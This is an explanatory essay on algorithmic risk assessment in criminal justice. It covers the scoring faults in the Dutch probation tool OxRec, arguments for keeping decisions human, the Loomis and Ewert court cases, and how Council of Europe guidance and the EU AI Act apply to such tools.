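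The training encouraged officers to defer to OxRec. Although the written material said that OxRec should only support their judgement, a training podcast told them that their judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. This was wrong, because even unstructured judgement does somewhat better than chance, and these officers had just completed a structured questionnaire. The podcast also suggested that an officer who disagreed with OxRec's band could check whether the percentage was only a point or two from the next one. That would be sensible if the percentage were correct, but the swap alone could shift a score by 11 points.

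The order of the steps and the podcast both increased the danger of automation bias, but even a sceptical officer would probably have missed the faults. If OxRec gave a man a 54% chance of reoffending when it should have given him 43%, both figures would look plausible, and whether he reoffended would not show which was right. The officer also could not see how much each fact had added to the score, although the same software showed the points for each item on Static-99R.

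An officer's approval could also make a faulty score look more reliable. If a judge read that OxRec rated a suspect as high risk and that the officer agreed, the judge might treat these as two independent assessments, even though the officer's was partly based on OxRec's.

A fault like the swap is much easier to see in a large group. With the correct formula, so few non-prisoners in the validation study scored above 50% for general reoffending that Fazel and colleagues considered the threshold useless for them. A monthly count of non-detained people in the high band could have signalled a problem within weeks of the launch. Arjen Schmidt of the inspectorate told NOS that the faults went unnoticed for so long because nobody was checking the systems, and that the service lacked the expertise to use them responsibly.

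### The pause and the government's reply

The inspectorate told the heads of the probation service about its first findings in July 2025. The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the rate of previous years, officers would have used it about 25,000 times between those dates.

The justice ministry's reply, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), is a letter from Rutte to parliament. He reported that the service had repaired the swap in autumn 2025 and made some other changes, but did not say whether these included the six-month rule. If they did not, the repair made the scores of people with short detentions worse until the pause. Rutte promised a full check of the software before anyone used OxRec again.

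Meanwhile, officers continue to assess risk with the RISC, and a colleague may review the result. Working without OxRec probably reduces accuracy only slightly, because structured judgement compares well with actuarial tools. The service still wants to use OxRec again once it has made the improvements, because it expects the tool to make advice more consistent and efficient.

The service did not pause Static-99R or the two related tools it uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Inspectors found no faults in the scoring of these tools, but the software does not calculate the combined rating that their manuals require, so officers have to work it out themselves. Only Static-99R has been tested in a Dutch validation study, which used data from 1995 to 2002 and did not examine calibration.

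In an exchange published as Struijs and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Struijs*, the MP Struijs asked how many serious violent offenders had been released early because of the errors. Van Bruggen, who had succeeded Rutte, replied that nobody could establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice, because advice always rests on human judgement. Van Bruggen also defended the delay, saying the service had needed time to prepare new working arrangements. Civil servants had been franker about the stakes in Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal briefing from a week before the report came out. They noted that probation advice influences whether a court detains a suspect before trial or imposes a particular sentence.

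The service could recalculate the scores if it kept the answers that officers entered, although Van Bruggen is right that nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement. It could then count how many real people had received the wrong band, and whether that band was too high or too low, and review the advice on anyone still in detention or under supervision. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published one yet.

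### Checks that would have found each fault

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Swapped formulas | Enter invented cases with and without detention, and compare the results with a hand calculation from the published formula |
| Short detentions misclassified | Include cases just below and just above six months, and repeat every test after each repair |
| Wrong drug weight | Compare each number in the code with the published one |
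| Changed definitions | Compare the wording on the officer's form with the original study, fact by fact |
| Old Swedish weights | Compare predictions with outcomes in recent Dutch cases every few years, and re-estimate the weights if they fit badly |
| No entry for severe mental illness | Compare predicted and observed reoffending among people known to have one |
| Neighbourhood and income as proxies | Refit the formula without them, and compare its accuracy and its errors for people with and without a migration background |

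Whoever calculates the expected answers for the software tests should work from the published research, not the programmers' design documents. Otherwise a mistake in the design will appear in both the software and the test, so the test will miss it.

Periodic revalidation would also have exposed the swap, but more slowly. Among 1,000 non-detained people with a correct score of 28%, the software would have predicted 350 reoffenders, but about 280 would have reoffended. The service would have had to follow people for two years and then wait for the courts to deal with any new offences, so it could have seen the discrepancy by about 2021. The first four checks in the table need no data on reoffending, so the service could have completed them before any officer used OxRec in 2018.

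## Arguments and laws for keeping the decision human

Dutch probation officers gave their own judgement in every case, yet OxRec's faults went unnoticed for seven years. A promise that "a human decides" can therefore mean very little, so it helps to specify the person's role. She might make the final decision and be free to depart from the score. She might only interview the prisoner and rate his attitudes, leaving a formula to combine the information. Or the formula might decide, and she might hear appeals. Five arguments for human judgement are common, but only some of them support giving a person the final decision.

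### Facts the tool never records

A tool with a fixed list of inputs leaves out almost everything about a person. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions* (Gottfredson and Moriarty, 2006) mentions an offender's demeanour and rare events in his life as things that a person can notice and an actuarial tool can't. A wing officer might know that a prisoner started a fight to get himself moved away from his drug dealer, while the record shows only the fight. No designer could anticipate every fact of this kind. Meehl's extreme example is a man whose broken leg will keep him from the cinema, even though a formula based on his habits predicts that he will go.

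But someone who notices a fact about an offender may not know how much it changes the risk. A man who stares at the floor throughout an interview may be ashamed, hostile or tired. Correctional staff in Ontario and the US federal system could use everything they knew when they overrode their tools, but their revised ratings predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

Gottfredson and Moriarty think the best results come from combining a professional's structured ratings with the actuarial score, preferably by a formula that researchers have fixed in advance and tested. They don't conclude that the professional should have the last word. With such a formula, an officer's observations would count, but the formula would set their weight. If officers thought that debts to other prisoners mattered, for example, the agency could add a rating for debt to the form and check after two years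 whether it improved the predictions.

This argument therefore mainly supports human gathering of information. It also supports a narrow power to depart from the score in real broken-leg cases.

### Why this person offends

Suppose two men are each scored at a 40% risk of violence. One robs people when he owes money for drugs, and the other attacks women who try to leave him. They need quite different treatment, but their scores don't show this. A list of criminogenic needs helps a little, since it would record the first man's drug use, but it doesn't show how the drug use leads to robbery.

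An actuarial tool needs only a correlation between a factor and reoffending. Roychowdhury and Adshead cite a finding that people who had killed a woman reoffended less often than people who had killed a man, so a female victim could count as a protective factor. The correlation may be real, perhaps because many of them killed a partner and had no other history of violence, but it doesn't help a psychiatrist whose patient killed his wife and now has a new girlfriend. The psychiatrist needs a formulation, which is a written explanation of what leads this patient to violence.

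The patient can also dispute a formulation. If staff write that he attacks people when drunk, he can point out that he was sober on two of the three occasions. Roychowdhury and Adshead would go further and have patients help write the scenarios staff use to plan for future risk.

A convincing explanation can be wrong. Roychowdhury and Adshead accept that clinicians tend to overlook evidence that doesn't fit their theories. They add that in team discussions of a patient, colleagues may shout down a dissenter, often the one arguing that the risk is lower, and that staff rarely give the patient's account as much weight as their own. They prefer structured professional judgement on ethical grounds and don't claim that it is necessarily more reliable or valid than a formula.

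The explanation and the probability can also come from different sources. A psychologist can plan a man's treatment from her account of why he offends, while the parole board uses a tool to estimate his probability of reoffending. The need for an explanation is therefore a good reason for a person to decide on the treatment, but explaining why he offends gives her no special ability to estimate how likely he is to reoffend.

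### The working relationship

Many of the steps that might prevent an offence depend on what people are willing to tell their officers. A man who has used cocaine for the first time in months may admit it to an officer he trusts, and she can get him a clinic appointment that week. A risk score calculated at the start of his sentence won't change to reflect the relapse.

Some evidence links good relationships between officers and the people they supervise to less reoffending. Skeem, Eno Louden and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing Relationship Quality in Mandated Community Treatment*, developed a questionnaire that measures how caring, fair, trusting and tough these relationships are. Among 90 people on probation who had a mental illness, those with better relationships later broke the rules of their probation less often. Kennealy, Skeem and colleagues (2012), in *Firm, Fair, and Caring Officer-Offender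 Relationships Protect Against Supervision Failure*, followed 109 parolees without a mental illness and found that better relationships went with fewer rearrests, even after allowing for personality and existing risk.

The result on rearrests is the stronger of the two because officers decide whether to report a broken rule and may overlook one by a client they like. Neither study can rule out that people already giving up crime are easier to get on with.

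Raynor, Ugwudike and Vanstone (2014), in *The Impact of Skills in Probation Work*, rated recorded interviews by probation staff in Jersey and found fewer reconvictions among people whose officers used a wider range of skills. The STICS trial by Bonta and colleagues is better evidence because the researchers chose at random which officers to train. About 25% of the trained officers' clients were reconvicted within two years, compared with about 40% of the other officers' clients. But the trial included only 143 clients, so the true difference could be much smaller, and many officers dropped out before supplying the recordings the researchers needed.

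If skilled officers do reduce reoffending, agencies should protect the time that officers spend with people, but this doesn't mean that officers should also decide how risky someone is. That power may damage the relationship between an officer and the person they supervise, because a man who knows that admitting to cocaine use will raise his risk level, or send him back to prison, has a reason to keep quiet. He might tell more to an officer who can say that a formula sets the number of appointments, although nobody seems to have tested this.

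The relationship between officer and offender is therefore a reason for people to supervise offenders and gather the information, but a poor one for giving an officer the final say on risk.

### Desert and mercy

A judge who sentenced by risk alone would give a prolific shoplifter a longer prison sentence than a 60-year-old man who had killed his wife and was unlikely to offend again. Almost nobody would accept this, because a sentence is also meant to reflect what the offender deserves for the crime.

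Desert also limits how far a court can justify detaining someone for what he might do. Roychowdhury and Adshead cite a calculation that, in a group where 10% of people would be violent, detaining those the VRAG flags would mean locking up about five people to prevent one violent act. They also mention Nigel Walker's suggestion that, given such error rates, detention may be defensible only to prevent a kind of harm the person has already done. On that view, a court could detain a man with a record of serious violence because he might be violent again, but could not detain a burglar because a tool predicted violence.

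Mercy is a separate reason for leniency. A judge might shorten a deserved sentence because the defendant is dying, or because he is the only person caring for a disabled brother. Neither fact makes his crime less serious, and caring for his brother may have no effect on his risk of reoffending.

A judge can do all of this without estimating the risk herself. In the 1970s the legal scholar Norval Morris proposed that desert should set the upper and lower limits of a sentence, and that judges could consider other aims when choosing a sentence within those limits. For example, a judge could decide that a robbery deserves three to five years, then consult a risk score to choose a sentence in that range. Legislators can also write rules about seriousness, as sentencing guidelines do, but mercy is harder to reduce to rules because the grounds for it vary so much.

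However, judges may use their discretion to be most merciful to people who resemble them or can afford a good lawyer. In the experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, the same risk assessment made judges more lenient towards an affluent offender and harsher towards a poor one. Judges should therefore give written reasons for leniency, so that a higher court can check whether others in the same position receive it too.

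Desert and mercy are strong reasons for a human to make the final decision at sentencing. They are weaker reasons at a parole hearing for a life prisoner in England, who has already served the part of the sentence meant as punishment, and weaker still when the only question is which rehabilitation course he should take.

### A hearing and an accountable decision-maker

Louisiana cancelled Calvin Alexander's parole hearing because of his risk score and told him by letter. Three years earlier, Alonzo Allen, who had the same score, was able to answer the parole board's questions. Even if the score was right about Alexander, many people would think the state wronged him by refusing to hear him. On this view, anyone who stands to lose their liberty should be able to reply to the case against them and should get reasons from someone accountable for the decision.

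Roychowdhury and Adshead make a similar point by comparing risk assessment with an exercise test for heart disease. A doctor explains the test and asks for consent, and a patient who does badly can't be kept in hospital against his will unless he lacks the capacity to decide for himself. A psychiatric patient may lose his liberty because of a risk assessment he was never asked to agree to. They suggest seeking consent, or at least telling a defendant that he need not take part.

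The best reply is that people are not very accountable either, and a published formula can at least be inspected. In *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) complain that critics of algorithms often forget that the alternative is unaided human judgement, which has its own hidden biases.

One of their examples, a 2011 study by Danziger and colleagues, is weaker than it looks. It found that judges made more lenient decisions shortly after a meal break, but Weinshall-Margel and Shapard soon pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break, which could explain much of the pattern. The comparison of magistrates in Harris County still supports the same general point, because the result there depended a good deal on who heard the case.

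Parole boards, like officers who override a score, tend to answer only for the people they wrongly treat as safe. A board that also wanted to answer for the people it wrongly refused would have to publish how many people it refused at each level of risk, and how often similar people reoffended after release.

How much human involvement a person is owed should depend on what is at stake. If a decision may keep someone in prison, a person should make it after a hearing. If a formula only reduces how often someone sees a probation officer, or gives a low-risk prisoner an earlier release date, no hearing is needed because the person affected has no grounds for complaint. For a moderate burden, such as more frequent appointments, a right of appeal is probably enough. It should cover both whether the record is correct and whether the score suits the person's case. Appeals against California's CSRA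 score cover only the record.

### When human oversight protects a bad tool

Some critics think that leaving the final decision to a human can make matters worse, because it falsely reassures people that a tool is safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools and shift the blame for mistakes onto front-line staff.

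The Dutch government's response to the errors in OxRec fits this pattern. Van Bruggen told parliament that nobody could trace their effect on the advice, because the advice always rests on human judgement. The government thus treated the officers' judgement, which was supposed to be a safeguard, as a reason not to count the harm.

Kent and colleagues describe another example from British policing: DASH, a list of questions about domestic abuse, stalking and "honour"-based violence. Its designers meant it to structure a conversation between an officer and a victim, and the officer grades the risk. In practice the grade determines who gets specialist help, so it works as a prediction. One study found that officers' predictions based on DASH were not much better than chance. Because DASH was officially only an aid to the officer, it did not get the scrutiny that a predictive tool normally would.

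Removing the officers would not have fixed OxRec or DASH. Green thinks an agency should have to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that staff can oversee it in the way the policy assumes. If staff catch almost no wrong scores in training cases, the agency can't count their review as a safeguard and must rely on testing the software instead.

### *State v. Loomis* and the secret formula

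American courts have mostly discussed human oversight as a question of how much weight a judge gives to a score. The leading case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

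Loomis's pre-sentence report included a COMPAS chart that put him at high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless relied on the chart. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

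He argued that using the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal proceedings, for three reasons:

- Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, so he could not check that his sentence rested on accurate information.
- COMPAS describes groups, and he had a right to an individual sentence.
- The tool took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three by a vote of 7–0, with two judges adding their own opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The same source reports that the tool's developer says he did not design it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

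Loomis based his objection to secrecy on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had passed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not fully seen. The Wisconsin judges thought Loomis's position was different because he had seen the same chart as the trial judge, and the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests. He could correct any wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading.

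Checking the answers behind a risk score does not verify the calculation. A Dutch suspect could have confirmed that all 13 of his OxRec answers were right and still received a score from the wrong formula. Loomis and his judge had the same information, but neither knew how the company had weighted it.

There can be good reasons for secrecy. Kent and colleagues point out that if police published their criteria, people might hide or manipulate the facts that count against them. That concern hardly applies to COMPAS risk scores, which depend largely on criminal history, because people can't change their past arrests. The problem of secrecy also extends beyond sentencing. McSherry (2025), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment and Expert Evidence*, warns that private companies' undisclosed algorithms raise legal and ethical problems for psychologists and psychiatrists who give evidence about risk.

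On individual sentencing, the court accepted that using the score as the deciding factor could violate due process, but it found no violation here because the score was one factor among several. It also held that including sex could make the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the trial judge relied on sex in sentencing him.

The court barred judges from using COMPAS to decide how severe a sentence is or whether to imprison someone, and from treating it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, quotes Justice Bradley as calling a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence. Judges can still use COMPAS for purposes such as diverting people from prison and setting the terms of probation.

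These limits are hard to reconcile with the result. The trial judge had cited the score as one reason for ruling out probation. The Supreme Court accepted this because he had other reasons and said he would have passed the same sentence without it. Any judge can meet that test by naming a second reason, and few people can know what they would have decided without information they have already seen. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, goes further and argues that the court failed to protect due process rights.

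The judges also required every pre-sentence report that includes COMPAS to warn courts that the company has kept the tool's weights secret, that nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin, that some studies suggest it may classify too many minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

These warnings are true, but a sentencing judge can do little with them. The opinion cites a 2007 report to California's prison department, which found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, and a 2010 study for the same department, which called COMPAS reliable. The Supreme Court judges said they were not in a position to evaluate the research, and an ordinary trial judge isn't either. It would be more useful to tell her how many people with each score had reoffended in Wisconsin.

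### *Ewert v. Canada* and untested tools

Two years later, in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether a prison service may use a tool at all without checking that it works for the people it assesses.

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He was serving two life sentences and had spent over 30 years in medium and maximum security. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners.

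A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about offenders as accurate as possible. The court ruled by seven votes to two that this duty covers risk scores and that the service had broken it. Officials had long known that the tools might be culturally biased and could have researched the problem, but they kept using the tools without doing so. The dissenting judges thought the statute required only accurate record-keeping, so the service had to record a test score correctly but did not have to prove that the test worked.

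The majority's reading makes more sense, because a meaningless score is poor information about a prisoner even if the service records it correctly.

Ewert lost his constitutional claims because he had not shown that the tools overstated the risk of Indigenous prisoners or were useless for them. The prison service had not done the research that might have proved either point. The court's remedy was a declaration that the service had failed in its duty, which did not in itself forbid the tools or change his security level.

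*Ewert* is still more useful to prisoners than *Loomis* in one respect, because it required the Canadian prison service to take reasonable steps to check its own tools, whereas Loomis had to find reasons to doubt a formula he could not see. *Ewert* also shows the limits of human oversight. Staff were already making the decisions about Ewert, and the court did not treat this as a substitute for validation. An officer can't correct for a tool's errors among Indigenous prisoners if nobody has measured those errors.

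### Council of Europe guidance

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states including the United Kingdom, wrote the European guidance that deals most directly with prisons and probation. Its recommendations are not binding, but governments and courts can use them as a standard.

The European Probation Rules of 2010 begin with the aim of reducing reoffending by building positive relationships with offenders. Under a 2014 recommendation on dangerous offenders, assessors may use validated risk tools alongside professional judgement and should be open about the limits of prediction. The recommendation also states that such tools are not designed to determine the sentence, which is close to the position in *Loomis*. Offenders should be involved in their own assessment and be able to see its conclusions.

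In October 2024 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 on the use of artificial intelligence and related digital technologies by prison and probation services. Under the recommendation, such technology should be necessary and proportionate, and should assist staff without replacing human contact with offenders. People should also be able to get a human review of decisions that affect their rights.

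These texts reflect most of the arguments above. They treat the relationship as part of the work, keep risk tools from setting the sentence, and provide for review by a person. But a review is only useful if the reviewer can find the error. If a Dutch suspect had asked for a review before 2025, the second officer would probably have relied on the same incorrect percentage as the first.

### The EU AI Act

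The European Union's AI Act, which binds the Netherlands but not the United Kingdom, bans the use of AI systems to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit an offence. Profiling here means using a computer to evaluate someone from personal data. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts.

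Other AI systems that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending count as high-risk. They are lawful but must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy, security and human oversight, among others.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

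| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk systems that assess reoffending | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for systems that public authorities already use, such as OxRec | 2 August 2030 |

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid gave the 2030 date in a report published before the amendment, so the probation service should check the date against the new text. The extra time may also end early, because an existing system must comply with the high-risk rules if its design changes significantly after they begin. Re-estimating OxRec's old Swedish weights might count as such a change.

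The inspectorate considers OxRec to be outside the AI Act's ban, although it resembles a banned system because it predicts offending from a profile. The inspectorate's reason is that an officer makes the final estimate and does not rely on the profile alone. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), agree that using OxRec without any human involvement would be prohibited.

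Much therefore depends on what the officer does with OxRec's answer. If she always copied it, the estimate would in effect come from profiling alone, even though her name was on it. The 78% agreement between officers and OxRec can't show whether this happened.

Under Article 14 of the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and ignore or reverse it. The inspectorate reports that the Dutch data protection authority has a similar standard for meaningful human intervention: the person who intervenes should know how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision.

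The officers who used OxRec could reverse its rating, and their review may have been enough to keep it outside the ban. But they knew too little about how it worked, so their review would probably not have met the standard in Article 14.

### Whether OxRec counts as AI

These rules apply only to "AI systems". The Dutch probation service told the inspectorate that OxRec was not one, because it doesn't keep learning while in use. The service misread the Act's definition, under which an AI system may adapt after it goes into use but doesn't have to. Bijlsma and colleagues point out that most machine-learning systems now in use don't adapt after that point.

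The harder question is whether a tool can "infer" how to turn inputs into a prediction. The inspectorate decided that OxRec can, because a computer estimated its weights from data on past prisoners whose later offences were known, but that Static-99R can't, because people devised its scoring rules. The two related tools that Dutch officers use for sexual offences, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, fell outside the Act for the same reason as Static-99R.

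Bijlsma and colleagues find this distinction unconvincing because Static-99R also rests on statistical research into which facts are associated with reoffending. The Act excludes systems that follow rules written only by people, but Bijlsma and colleagues think this exception is meant for tasks such as searching a database for every customer who bought a certain product last month.

They considered two arguments for treating OxRec as ordinary statistics rather than AI. The first relies on the European Commission's exclusion of very simple predictions, but OxRec is more complicated than the predictions its guidelines exclude, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The second is that a method only counts as AI if it discovers patterns by itself. OxRec's researchers chose the facts and how to combine them, and the computer only estimated the weights, whereas a neural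 network might find for itself that young people with many convictions form a separate group. But computer scientists call some spam filters machine learning even though those filters also only estimate weights within a structure that people have chosen.

The inspectorate's distinction could have odd results. If a European agency converted OxRec's weights into points, as the designers of the OASys Violence Predictor did with theirs, it might claim that people had written the final rules, although the scores would hardly change. Bijlsma and colleagues also point out that officers can fill in some of these tools on paper, and a paper form is not a "machine-based system", so the Act could cover a calculation only when it is done on a computer.

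The distinction also does not match how much staff rely on a tool. Dutch officers' final judgements agreed with the tools for sexual offences in 82.1% of cases, slightly more often than with OxRec. This may be because officers train for about six months to assess these men, but that is no reason to regulate these tools less.

Bijlsma and colleagues warn that a wider definition of AI could turn the AI Act into a law about statistics, since schools, lenders and hospitals all use similar methods. A narrow definition would leave out tools that affect people's liberty, although the Act expressly names the assessment of reoffending as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues don't choose between the two, and expect the Court of Justice of the European Union will have to decide. In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission favours a wide reading.

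Some legal protections apply whether or not a tool counts as artificial intelligence. The inspectorate found that data protection law required a privacy impact assessment for all four Dutch tools, because they all profile people, and that the probation service had not done any. The Council of Europe's 2024 recommendation also covers "related digital technologies", so a prison service can't avoid it simply by arguing that its tool isn't artificial intelligence. This broader coverage is more sensible for risk assessment, because a prisoner has the same interest in an accurate score whether a neural network produced it or an officer added it up by hand.
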